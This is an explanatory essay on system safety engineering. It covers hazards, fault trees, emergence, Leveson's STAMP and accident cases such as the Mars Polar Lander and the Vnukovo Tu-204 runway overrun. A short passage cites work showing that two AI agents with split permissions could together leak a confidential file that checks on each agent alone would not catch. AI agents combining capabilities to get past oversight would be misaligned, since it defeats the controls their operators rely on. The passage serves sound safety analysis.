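# Hazards as properties of whole systems in safety engineering, and how far the idea applies to AI

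## Background: hazards, failures and the older methods of safety analysis

System safety is a branch of engineering that deals with accidents in complicated systems such as missiles, aircraft, chemical plants and hospitals. It developed in the American missile programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of the whole system, which includes the machinery, the people who run it, and the organisations that employ, supply and regulate them. In their view, checking every part is not enough to show that the system is safe.

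Its best-developed modern form comes from Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at MIT. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) looked back on forty years in safety engineering, during which she helped write the accident reports on the Columbia space shuttle, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon. She developed STAMP, a model that explains accidents as failures of control. She is also the leading critic of earlier methods, and most of the usual arguments against them are hers.

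Whether this way of thinking applies to artificial intelligence is a newer question. A general-purpose model is an AI model that people can use for many tasks its developer did not specify in advance. An office might use it to draft contracts, and a hospital might use the same model to sort patients' messages. An AI agent is a general-purpose model with tools and some freedom to act, so it can run programs, send email or buy things to pursue a goal that a person has set.

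### Losses, hazards and failures

A loss, or accident, is an outcome that the people concerned consider unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual for working engineers, counts leaked secrets and ruined reputations as losses, along with death, damage and failed missions.

A hazard is a state of the system that, together with bad conditions around it, leads to a loss. The handbook's example is a nuclear power plant. People die if the plant releases radioactive material, a city lies nearby and the wind blows toward it. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over the city, but they can do something about the release, so the release is the hazard. A hazard must also be a state that nobody wants. An aircraft in flight might crash, but being in flight is not a hazard because aircraft are built to fly. Finally, a hazard describes the whole system rather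 than one part of it, so "brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and the hazard itself would be something like a car coming too close to an obstacle.

A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires. Leveson's 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. The brakes did not fail, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance. By the same reasoning, a part that follows a bad specification has not failed, however much damage it does.

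Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. Engineers often express it as the mean time between failures. Safety is the absence of losses, and a system can have either property without the other. A chemical plant that makes its product every day for years while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood is reliable but unsafe. Old railway semaphores show how a system can be safe without being reliable. A signalman worked the signal arm by cable, and if the cable broke, weights pulled the arm down to STOP. Rotten cables would have made the railway unreliable by stopping trains needlessly, but the broken signals would not have caused collisions.

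Safety and reliability can even conflict. A stronger tank bursts less often, but it does more damage when it bursts because the pressure inside is higher. Safety also depends on the surroundings in a way that reliability does not. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun works equally well in both places, so testing it would not reveal the difference in safety.

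### The missile programmes

Aviation's older approach to safety was called "fly-fix-fly", which meant investigating a crash, correcting its cause and flying again. Leveson's *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (2003) describes how the American military came to find this inadequate. Between 1952 and 1966 the US Air Force lost 7,715 aircraft, and 8,547 people died in them. The Air Force blamed pilots for most of these accidents. Many flight engineers in industry thought that explanation too simple and argued that designers had to build safety into aircraft, as they did performance and structural strength.

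Accidents with ballistic missiles could not be blamed on pilots, because the missiles had none. Within 18 months of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles becoming operational, four of them exploded in their silos during tests. One of these accidents was caused by the elevator that raised the missile to the surface. Its designers had chosen counterweights for raising a fuelled missile, but had not considered that, unless there was a war, the crew would also have to lower it while it was still fuelled. On the first attempt to do so, the drive mechanism held until the last five feet. The missile then fell, and the explosion turned a silo 40 feet across into a hole about 100 feet across.

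Investigators found so many deficiencies that the Air Force judged it cheaper to retire the weapon and speed up work on its successor, Minuteman. Learning from accidents works tolerably well when each one destroys an aircraft, but even one accident with a nuclear warhead is unacceptable, so engineers had to look for hazards before anything went wrong. The Air Force published the first military specification for system safety in 1962, and Minuteman became the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. The Department of Defense extended the requirement to all its development contracts in 1966 and issued a general standard, MIL-STD-882, in 1969. NASA adopted the approach after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts at Cape Kennedy in 1967.

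The new discipline moved safety work to an earlier stage of design. Leveson cites an estimate that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the first phases of a project, when engineers can still remove a hazard instead of adding protective equipment to a finished design.

### Three older methods

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from the parts. The US military published a guideline for it in 1949, according to *History of Risk Assessment* (Rausand and Haugen). The analyst lists the components, the ways each can fail, how often each kind of failure occurs, and what it does to the system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In 90 percent of failures, the amplifier stops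 working and the other keeps the system running. The remaining 10 percent are short circuits and various rarer faults, and the analysts assume that any of these brings down the whole system. Each amplifier therefore contributes 0.0001, and the system has a 0.0002 chance of failing from a single fault. Someone who assumed that only a double failure mattered would have multiplied 0.001 by 0.001 and got one in a million, which is 200 times too low. FMEA is useful because it makes the analyst consider how a part fails as well as how often.

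HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, comes from the chemical industry. A team goes through the drawings of a plant section by section and asks what would happen if the flow, pressure or temperature departed from what the designers intended, using prompt words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to suggest deviations. Because it starts from deviations, HAZOP covers more than FMEA, which starts from failures. A flow can be too high, for example, even when every pump and valve is working properly. However, chemical companies have often analysed hazards only when the design was nearly finished or the plant was already built. Leveson points out that by then the only affordable remedy may be another protective device.

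Fault tree analysis works backward from a disaster to its causes. Bell Telephone Laboratories devised it in 1962 in a study of Minuteman's launch controls, and Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, from about 1963, gave the contractors the task of calculating the probability of an inadvertent launch. The analyst puts one unwanted event at the top of a diagram, identifies what could cause it, then does the same for each cause, stopping at events whose probability is known. Logical "gates" join the levels. An event above an AND gate happens only if all the events directly below it happen, while an event above an OR gate happens if any one of them does. The events at the bottom can include human errors as well as hardware failures.

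Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unwanted event is a storage tank overflowing. A level sensor is supposed to shut off the inflow when the tank is full, and if it does not, a relief valve is supposed to carry the excess away. An overflow needs both to fail, so the two failures meet at an AND gate. Say the sensor fails with probability 0.001 and the valve with probability 0.01. Then

$$P(\text{overflow}) = 0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001$$

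or one chance in 100,000. The tree can go deeper. If the sensor fails whenever its float sticks (0.0006) or its wiring breaks (0.0004), those two events sit below an OR gate, and for numbers this small it is accurate enough to add them, which gives back the 0.001.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more likely. If everything that disables the sensor, such as a hard frost, also disables the valve, then an overflow is as likely as a sensor failure. Its probability is then 0.001, a hundred times the calculated figure.

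Boeing told contractors to treat failures as random and to start from the system "as designed, properly connected and properly operated". These assumptions make it hard to account for a flawed design, like the elevator with its counterweights.

The people who taught fault trees knew that the results could mislead. Vesely and colleagues warn that a naive analyst will produce absurd failure probabilities such as 10⁻¹⁶, and that such a figure only means that the system will fail in some way the analyst left out. They also warn that when several contractors each deliver a sound subsystem, the assembled system may fail in ways that nobody could see from the parts. Users of the older methods therefore seem to have known that interactions could be dangerous, but they had to rely on judgement to identify them because the calculations did not reveal them.

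These methods are still in use. NASA turned away from probabilistic calculations early in the Apollo programme, when an estimate of the chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back was unacceptably low, and it relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes the agency's return to fault trees and credits probabilistic analysis with exposing weaknesses that some of the best engineers had missed. Fault tree analysis now has an international standard, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* lists aviation software and nuclear instrumentation among the fields whose safety rules require it.

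### When analysing the parts is enough

FMEA and fault trees both rest on decomposition: divide the system into pieces, study each one, and combine the results. For some properties this works perfectly. Anyone who wants the weight of a machine can weigh the parts and add. Leveson and Thomas list four assumptions that have to hold for the procedure to give a true answer:

1. Each component or subsystem operates independently. (Where the analyst is dealing with events, each depends only on its immediate neighbours in the chain.)
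2. A component acts the same when an engineer examines it alone as when it plays its part in the whole.
3. Components and events are free of feedback loops and other indirect interactions.
4. An analyst can examine the interactions two at a time and combine them into a total.

A system's weight satisfies all four assumptions. Leveson and Thomas grant that older electromechanical systems came close enough to satisfying them, and that they still hold for certain properties of modern systems. They object to applying them to safety in systems full of software.

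Software is hard to analyse with these methods even apart from the four assumptions, because it does not fail at random. A manufacturer can test a thousand valves to learn how often they fail as they wear out. A program does not wear out, and it normally does the same thing whenever it gets the same inputs in the same state, so any error recurs every time and in every copy. How often those inputs occur depends on where the program is running, so an analyst cannot take a failure rate from a parts catalogue and enter it on a fault tree. Redundant software does not help much either. Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* describes a NASA experimental aircraft that carried two versions of its control software to protect against programming errors. Every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control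 software worked perfectly.

Independence is also harder to secure than it looks. Leveson and Thomas take an example from Bartley and Lingberg of the US Federal Aviation Administration, in which an aircraft's flap controller sends the other computers a yes-or-no signal, "flaps extended". The signal could mean that the flaps have reached their first setting or only that they have left the "up" position, or it could mean either of these things about the pilot's lever. The difference matters because the flaps may need five to ten seconds to reach the first setting, and after a hydraulic failure the lever can move while the flaps stay where they are. If the flap team changes the source of the signal from the flaps to the lever, the format stays the same, so the written interface specification does not change, and the flap controller passes all its own tests. But any other function that relied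 on the old meaning may now be wrong, and its designers have no reason to check it.

The second and third assumptions are harder to maintain when a system includes people. Leveson and Thomas report that the rudder pedals in a flight simulator at the University of Graz kept breaking, although they were the same pedals used in the certified aircraft. Ioana Koglbauer traced the cause to the simulator's software, which did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as a real aircraft comes to a stop. The pilots were waiting to feel the dip, so they braked harder and longer than they needed to. An engineer who studied only the pedals or only the pilots would have ordered stronger pedals or more training, but the remedy was to give the pilots the missing cue.

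The fourth assumption can fail in ordinary circumstances. For example, if three programs share a processor that can run any two of them together but is overloaded by all three, testing them in pairs would not reveal the problem.

Statistics on the whole system avoid these problems for a fleet of similar machines with a long service record. A new design has no such record, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes* for a 2016 course on system safety point out.

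Fault trees are still useful despite these limits. An engineer can see from the tree for the overflowing tank that the sensor and the valve both matter. A team that checked the flap change with every user of the signal, as Bartley and Lingberg recommend, could have caught the problem without a new theory of accidents. But when one of the four assumptions fails, the number at the top of the tree covers only the routes to disaster that the analyst thought to draw, and engineers can no longer safely read it as the probability of the disaster.

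## How accidents happen when no component has failed

An analyst who looks only for failures can miss an accident in which every part works as designed. Leveson calls this a system accident, one that arises from interactions among components and not from the failure of any of them. Two of her standard examples are a chemical reactor in England and a spacecraft sent to Mars. The original accounts of both are less clear-cut than her summaries, so both are worth checking for parts that violated their specifications.

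### The batch reactor

In *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations*, Kletz (1981) described the reactor accident to his colleagues at ICI, a British chemical company where he advised on safety. The reactor belonged to another firm. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst, which speeds up the reaction, and the flow of cooling water to a condenser that carried away the heat. The programmers' only instruction for emergencies was that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm.

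One day the computer had just added catalyst and begun to increase the cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and held the water at its low initial flow. The operators looked for the cause of the low oil level and found that the signal was false, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve opened and released the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

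The low-oil signal was false, so the sensor or something connected to it failed, although Leveson concludes that no component did. The computer followed its instructions, and the relief valve did its job. The sensor failure explains very little, because a true signal would also have frozen the controls. An engineer who listed the sensor's failure modes would have had little reason to worry about a false low-oil reading, since its obvious result is a needless alarm. The danger came from holding the controls still during the few minutes when the cooling had to increase.

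A team had carried out a HAZOP-type study of the plant before the accident. Kletz complained that its members treated the computer as a "black box" that would do what they wanted without their having to understand it. He thought they should have asked how the computer would respond to every possible deviation, including the loss of a signal, and what would happen next. He also objected to giving computers or people blanket instructions of the form "when a fault develops, do this", because the right response to a fault during start-up may be wrong later in the batch.

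### The Mars Polar Lander

The Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and NASA never heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a board to find out why. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the lander was probably lost because its software shut down the landing engines too early.

The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over. Each of its three legs therefore had a magnetic sensor that gave a signal when the foot met the ground. The software read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a touchdown. A separate switch in the program prevented it from stopping the engines until the radar showed that the lander was 40 metres above the surface. JPL reconstructed what happened next:

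1. At about 1,500 metres the legs swung out, and the jolt set off the sensors briefly. In tests these false signals lasted from 5 to 33 milliseconds on average. Any signal of 20 milliseconds or more was bound to cover two readings, and the software then stored the value "true" for a touchdown on that leg.
2. The legs settled and the sensors went back to reading correctly, but nothing in the program reset the stored value.
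3. At 40 metres the software tested each sensor by checking whether it was wrongly signalling a touchdown at that moment. None was, so they all passed.
4. The program now had a stored touchdown, a sensor marked as good, and an open switch. It stopped the engines. The lander was falling at about 13 metres per second and would have hit the ground at about 22, or 50 miles an hour.

Nobody can confirm this, because the lander was not designed to send data during its descent. The board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one. Engineers deployed the legs of the next lander twice in a cold vacuum chamber, and both times at least one leg gave a signal that would have stopped the engines.

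The sensors had not failed. Engineers knew that they gave a false signal when the legs deployed. Whether the software failed depends on which requirements it is judged against. Under the system requirements, the software had to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the processor load steady, but it must not use the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, later changed to 40. Engineers left out the sentence restricting use of the readings when they carried these requirements over into the software specification. The program therefore met the software specification but violated the system requirements. Leveson is right that the components satisfied their specified requirements only if "specified" refers to the software specification.

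Leveson and Thomas write that the software engineers decided to start reading the sensors early. JPL says it was a system requirement, based on trouble that other missions had had with sudden changes in processor load. In JPL's account, then, a sensible precaution against one problem helped to cause another.

Engineers had several chances to catch the mistake. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 revealed the false signals, but two weeks later the software team reviewed the code without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a team deployed the legs with the landing software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed on the footpads to check it, but did not deploy the legs again. Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts drew a fault tree that included a premature touchdown signal, but the contractor's description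 of the software convinced them that it was not a concern. The older method therefore identified the dangerous event but did not show the experts how the software could produce it.

A test of the next lander revealed the flaw. An engineer pressed the touchdown button too soon, released it, and was surprised when the engines shut down early. The fix was one line of code that reset the stored value.

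### What "emergent" means

Leveson describes safety as an emergent property. In the modest sense of the word, a property is emergent if it depends on how the parts interact, so that nobody can find it by examining them one at a time. *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality* (2016) offers a formal version. A property is compositional if its value for the whole is a function of the values of the same property for the parts, as with mass. Otherwise it is emergent. The paper's example is the resonance frequency of a circuit made from a resistor, an inductor and a capacitor. None of the three has a resonance frequency of its own, but for a simple series circuit an engineer can calculate it from the inductance *L* and the capacitance *C*:

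$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

A property could also be emergent in a much stronger sense, if nobody could derive it even from complete knowledge of the parts and their arrangement. Some philosophers have believed this about consciousness. If it were true of safety, hazard analysis would be pointless, and engineers would have to go back to learning from crashes. Some of Leveson's language suggests this stronger sense, as when she writes of "emergent or irreducible properties". But her argument depends only on the modest sense, and her examples support only that. Anyone who had compared the leg test results with a diagram of the landing software could have predicted that the engines would stop.

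A small invented calculation shows how much an interaction can change. Suppose that a plant has two processes, each with a controller that halves any deviation from the desired value at every step. A deviation of 1 becomes 0.5, then 0.25, and after ten steps it is below 0.001. Now suppose that each process also picks up 0.8 of the other's deviation. If *x* and *y* are the deviations now, and *x′* and *y′* are the deviations one step later, then

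$$x' = 0.5x + 0.8y$$
$$y' = 0.8x + 0.5y$$

If both deviations start at 1, they become 1.3, then 1.69, and reach nearly 14 after ten steps. They grow by 30 percent a step because 0.5 and 0.8 add to 1.3. This growth is easy to calculate from the two equations together, but neither equation shows it without its coupling term.

Even a test of the whole plant could mislead. If an engineer disturbs only the first process, setting *x* to 1 and leaving *y* at 0, *x* falls to 0.5 at the next step, exactly as it would in isolation. It then rises to 0.89 at the second step and passes 1 at the third. If the engineer instead pushes the two processes by equal amounts in opposite directions, the deviations shrink by 70 percent a step, and the coupled plant looks more stable than either process alone.

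### Whether such accidents are inevitable

The term "system accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), prompted by the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that its operators do not expect and cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if its processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can stop it. Nuclear plants have both characteristics. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department rarely causes another to fail within minutes. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple.

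Perrow thought better management could not solve the problem. Operators need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but they need to follow set procedures immediately when it is tightly coupled, and he did not believe one organisation could do both. Adding safety devices might not help either, since each device is another part that can interact with the rest. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare. He recommended abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but thought society could tolerate and improve chemical plants and air travel.

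Perrow's definition covers several failures, often small ones, that combine in an unexpected way, while Leveson's includes accidents with no failures at all. The reactor, with its false oil signal and unlucky timing, arguably fits his definition better than hers. So does a case that Leveson and Thomas describe. Lithium-ion batteries on an airliner malfunctioned twice in two weeks in 2013, although the manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had fans and valves to clear smoke from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them.

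Leveson accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis. She writes that engineers are building systems "beyond our ability to intellectually manage", and she blames software in particular, because it removes the physical limits that used to keep machines simple. But she thinks designers can prevent system accidents by placing constraints on how the parts interact. She draws a parallel with the high-pressure steam engine, whose boilers exploded often in the first half of the nineteenth century. Safety devices did little good because engineers did not understand what went on inside a boiler. Accident rates fell rapidly once they did.

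A limit on the coupling between the two processes is an example of such a constraint. If each process picked up 0.4 of the other's deviation instead of 0.8, a shared deviation would shrink by 10 percent a step. With any coupling below 0.5, the deviation dies away even if neither process gets better at correcting itself.

This reply works for interactions that somebody has found, but Perrow was worried about the ones nobody has found. The lander's flaw went unnoticed through reviews, tests and a panel of experts, and came to light because someone let go of a button. It was hard to find even though correcting it took one line. On the other hand, complexity and coupling are partly the designers' choice. JPL judged in hindsight that it would have been better not to read the touchdown sensors above 40 metres, which would have removed the interaction without anyone having to foresee it. Perrow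 also called such accidents inevitable, but his theory does not predict whether they will happen every ten years or every ten thousand, and a society deciding whether to keep a technology would want to know.

### Whether a wrong requirement is just another failed component

A sceptic could reply that these accidents do involve component failures. Somebody wrote a bad instruction for the reactor's computer, and somebody left a sentence out of the lander's software specification. If requirements or the people who write them count as components, then each accident involved a failed component and no new category is needed.

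For the lander, this is largely right. The correct requirement existed, and the engineers made a mistake when they copied it. An ordinary quality check, comparing the two documents line by line, would have revealed the omission without any theory of emergence.

The reactor is a harder case for the sceptic, because there is no sign that a better instruction was ever written and then lost. Leaving the controls alone is a reasonable response to many faults. Seeing the danger here required noticing that a fault might occur just after the computer had added catalyst. The sceptic can still say that the requirement failed, but only by comparing it with what the whole plant needed, which means studying the interactions.

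Sometimes it is not even clear which requirement was wrong. Leveson and Thomas describe a rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled on ferries with their engines off, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the disabled cars blocked the decks until enough tow trucks arrived. The device suited a car park, and the ferries were working normally. Either the rental company or the ferry operator could have prevented the problem, but neither had broken a rule or written one that was wrong for its own business.

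Calling an accident a component failure also affects what engineers do afterwards, because the usual remedies for component failure are stronger parts and spare parts. A second computer with the same instruction would also have frozen the reactor's controls, and the lander's software would have passed further tests against its own specification.

Not every hazard comes from interactions. Stoop (2016), in *Safety; a system state or property?*, argues that the analysis should also cover the intrinsic hazards of a technology. If the reactor had held a smaller quantity of chemicals, or less harmful ones, the release would have done less damage whatever the computer did.

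### Dividing a safety goal among subsystems

Large projects have to divide their work among teams and suppliers, so somebody has to turn a safety goal for the whole system into goals for its parts. Emergence in the modest sense does not rule this out. *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety designs and arguments, describes safety as emerging from the parts of a system and its environment, but also holds that engineers can restate it as a composite of component properties. If *G* is the goal for the system and *G*₁ to *Gₙ* are the goals for the parts, the division is sound when

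$$G_1 \text{ and } G_2 \text{ and } \dots \text{ and } G_n \;\Rightarrow\; G$$

When engineers divide a system's goal among its parts, the system must meet its goal whenever every part meets its own. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes two ways a division can fall short. The component requirements may allow something the system requirements forbid, or omit something the system requirements demand. The paper's example is a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. Its brakes can be required to slow the car at least as sharply as the computer requests. A supplier can test this requirement on its own, but meeting it protects pedestrians only if another component is responsible for requesting enough braking in time.

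Engineers can sometimes prove that they have divided a system's requirements soundly among its parts. *Functional requirements decomposition in set-based design* (2022) considers a project in which each supplier divides its requirements among further suppliers, who all work independently. The finished parts will satisfy the original requirement if, at every level, the sub-requirements are compatible with each other and together are at least as strict as the requirement above them. *Correct-by-construction* (Sun, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2019) presents a partly automated method for finding sub-requirements with this guarantee and demonstrates it on a cruise control system.

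For the coupled processes, "halve your own deviation when running alone" is a bad subgoal, because both processes can meet it while the plant runs out of control. "Keep your next deviation within half of your present one plus 0.4 of your neighbour's" is better, because it covers the interaction. If both processes meet this second subgoal, the larger of the two deviations falls by at least 10 percent a step, whatever the starting point. Each team can test its own process by feeding in an artificial deviation from the neighbour.

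In real systems, engineers can often only partly divide a safety goal into goals for subsystems. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, defined emergent and composable behaviour mathematically and identified special cases in which engineers can partly divide an emergent safety goal. They then derived goals for the key subsystems of a semi-autonomous vehicle and monitored both system and subsystem goals while an implementation of the vehicle ran. The vehicle sometimes violated a system goal when the subsystem monitors detected nothing, so meeting the subsystem goals did not guarantee that the system goal was met. But the subsystem monitors did detect some of the system-level violations, and monitoring both levels exposed errors that a human tester might have missed.

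Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a related result about AI agents. Two agents that cannot reach a forbidden capability separately may be able to reach it together, if what it requires is split between them. For example, one agent might be able to read a confidential file but not send messages, while another can send messages but not read the file. Checking each agent separately would reveal no way to leak the file. Spera's counterexample is deliberately minimal, so it shows that separate checks can be insufficient, but not how often they are.

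Even a sound division depends on assumptions about the surroundings. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software prevented the pilots from using the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, until it detected a landing. It did this partly by checking the weight on the wheels and how fast they were spinning. On one very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water and the software did not detect the landing. The pilots could not use the reversers, and the aircraft ran off the end.

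A proof also covers only the goals that somebody thought to write down. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby imagines engineers who verify every component, then verify that the design has properties P, Q and R, and still see the system fail because of a property S they never considered. He suggests that S may be hard to think of because the vocabulary used for the components has no term for it. He compares this to phantom traffic jams, which form on a busy road without any accident or obstruction. An engineer could describe a single car completely without mentioning traffic jams.

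## Safety as control: feedback, process models and the hierarchy of controllers

By about 2000, Leveson had spent twenty years watching engineers try, with little success, to apply the older methods to systems full of software. She decided that the methods were based on too narrow an idea of what causes accidents, and in 2004 she published STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to replace that idea.

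STAMP explains an accident by identifying a safety constraint that nothing enforced. A safety constraint is a limit that the system's behaviour must stay within to avoid a hazardous state. The constraint was a maximum temperature for the batch reactor and a maximum force of impact for the Mars Polar Lander. Broken parts still matter, but an analyst who finds one must also ask why it broke and why nothing protected the system from the consequences.

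Some controls, which Leveson calls passive, enforce a constraint just by being there. Her example in *Engineering a Safer World* is a high-power electrical outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door. Opening the door breaks the circuit, so nobody can touch a live outlet. An active control for the same outlet would need a sensor to detect the open door and a controller to cut the power, and both would have to work before a hand reached the outlet. Designers often have good reasons to choose active controls, which can be lighter and more flexible and can work over long distances, but the added parts create more ways for the control to fail.

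### The control loop

An active control forms a loop in which a controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a machine, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback about its state. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state and how the process behaves. A thermostat's process model contains little more than the current and set temperatures. An air traffic controller's is far larger, because it has to cover many aircraft and where each one is going.

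Leveson takes four conditions for control from W. Ross Ashby, an early theorist of cybernetics:

1. The controller has a goal. In STAMP the goal is to enforce a safety constraint.
2. It can affect the state of the process.
3. It has a model of the process.
4. It can find out what state the process is in.

Control can fail when any one of these is missing. If a thermostat's thermometer sticks at 15 degrees and the setting is 20, the heating stays on however hot the room gets, even though nothing is wrong with the switch or the rule for using it.

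A person who supervises an automatic controller needs a model of the process and a model of the automation. Leveson cites surveys in which many operators of high-tech systems did not understand how their automation worked. She also argues, against a common view, that software can be critical to safety even if it only gives advice. If a pilot acts on the advice, the software is part of the control loop, and an error in it can cause an accident.

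Operators got feedback more easily when they stood next to the machinery and could hear it, feel it shake and notice a gauge needle flicker. Once operators moved to a control room, designers had to decide in advance what the operators would need to know. At Three Mile Island, an indicator reflected the electrical command to a valve, but the operators took it to show the valve's actual position.

Feedback can also be accurate but too old. Suppose, in an invented example, that a tank suddenly becomes 1 metre too full, and that once a minute a controller drains or adds exactly the amount that the gauge calls for. If *x* is the excess at minute *t*, and the gauge reading is *d* minutes old, then

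$$x_{t+1} = x_t - x_{t-d}$$

With a current reading (*d* = 0), the excess is gone after one minute. With a reading one minute old, the controller keeps draining after the level is already right, and the level keeps swinging between 1 metre too high and 1 metre too low. With a reading two minutes old, the swings grow, and the level is 2 metres too low after five minutes and 4 metres too high after ten. No part has failed, and every reading was correct when the gauge took it. The controller could avoid these lasting or growing swings by allowing for corrections it has already made, which requires a better process model, or by correcting only a quarter of the excess each time.

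### What can go wrong in the loop

Leveson classifies accident causes by where they occur in the control loop. Either the controller took the wrong action for the situation, or it took the right one and the action had no effect. Wrong actions include doing nothing, acting too early or too late, and stopping too soon.

A controller may act wrongly because of bad instructions from above. In 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The F-15s had jam-resistant radios, and their pilots had orders to switch to an ordinary mode when contacting any aircraft on a list of those without such radios. The list omitted the Black Hawks, which also lacked them, so the helicopters could not hear the fighters' broadcasts.

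The controller's own rule may also be wrong, as with the reactor computer that had to leave everything as it was whenever a fault occurred. The right rule can be hard to state even in hindsight. Leveson turns the reactor's temperature limit into a requirement that the software always keep the water valve open when the catalyst valve is open. But water was already flowing when the alarm came, though too slowly, so the plant could have met this requirement and still overheated. A sufficient rule would have to cover the amount of water, for example by requiring the flow to keep increasing until it could carry away the heat of the reaction.

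Leveson thinks accidents arising from interactions most often happen because the controller's process model does not match the process. The model may be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, false or late. The controller can also misread correct feedback. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, the control software treated an error message from the inertial reference system as flight data. It then commanded the engine nozzles based on a false estimate of which way the rocket was pointing.

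Even a correct command may not take effect, because a valve sticks or a unit has lost its power supply.

Problems also arise when two controllers share a process or control neighboring ones. In 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew obeyed its on-board collision warning system and the other obeyed the air traffic controller on the ground. The planes would not have collided if both crews had followed the warning system or both had followed the controller. Jacques Leplat, whose studies of the steel industry Leveson draws on, found a plant where a broken signal between the blast furnace and the transport department went unrepaired because each department was waiting for the other to fix it. He also found that 67 percent of incidents with material damage happened in areas where groups worked together, although these were a small share of all work areas.

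### The landing at Moscow

On 29 December 2012 a Tupolev Tu-204 airliner with eight crew members and no passengers ran off the end of a runway at Moscow's Vnukovo airport and hit an embankment, killing five of the crew. Leveson and Thomas use the accident as an example of a loss without component failures. In their account, a soft touchdown in a crosswind did not trigger the switches that detect weight on the wheels, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed the reversers would work as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner, which made the aircraft accelerate.

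The Interstate Aviation Committee (IAC) investigated the accident, and its report, *TU-204 RA-64047 29.12.2012* (2013), gives more detail. The crew had planned to approach at 210 km/h but flew up to 45 km/h faster, and they landed about 950 metres along a 3,060-metre runway. The aircraft settled gently onto its left wheels. A switch on each main landing-gear leg registers a landing once the leg carries about 5.5 tonnes, and the automatic systems needed signals from both legs at once. Without both signals, the reversers stayed locked and the spoilers, wing panels that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, stayed down.

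The crew then pulled the reverse lever to maximum in one movement, and the engines pushed the aircraft forward. Its speed had fallen to just over 200 km/h and rose again to 240. The extra speed took weight off the wheels, which made it even harder to trigger both switches. The wheel brakes were little use because each needed a compressed leg. After about eight seconds the crew gave up on reverse thrust, and five seconds later they tried it again with the same result. The aircraft left the runway at 215 km/h. Rough ground finally compressed both legs, and the spoilers came up.

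Two process models were wrong during those 32 seconds on the runway. The automatic systems treated the aircraft as not fully landed, and the crew expected that pulling the lever would slow it down. The software lacked a signal, but the crew had better feedback than the handbook's version suggests. Two seconds after they pulled the lever, the flight engineer called out that the reversers had not deployed.

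The aircraft also had a component fault. The IAC found no fault in the switches, but the mechanism that controlled and locked the reversers was out of adjustment on both engines, which is why they produced forward thrust when the crew pulled the lever in one movement. The flight manual required pilots to stop at a low setting first and check that the reversers had opened, and to raise the spoilers by hand if they did not come up automatically.

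STAMP can still add to this explanation, because the bad adjustment and the bad technique both had earlier causes. The maintenance manuals for the aircraft and the engine contradicted each other. Aviation Safety Network's English list of the investigators' eleven contributing factors includes the airline's slowness to act after a serious incident with another of its Tu-204s nine days earlier. The airline had also failed to supervise the captain's proficiency checks properly, so nobody corrected his habit of approaching too fast.

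The manufacturer, United Aircraft, drew attention to the crew's role. FlightGlobal reported that the company's test pilots engaged the reversers incorrectly in a newer version of the aircraft, let it accelerate to 230 km/h, then raised the spoilers by hand, braked and stopped on the runway. The crew at Vnukovo therefore still had the means to save the aircraft, although the test pilots, unlike them, already knew what was wrong.

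### From the operator to the legislature

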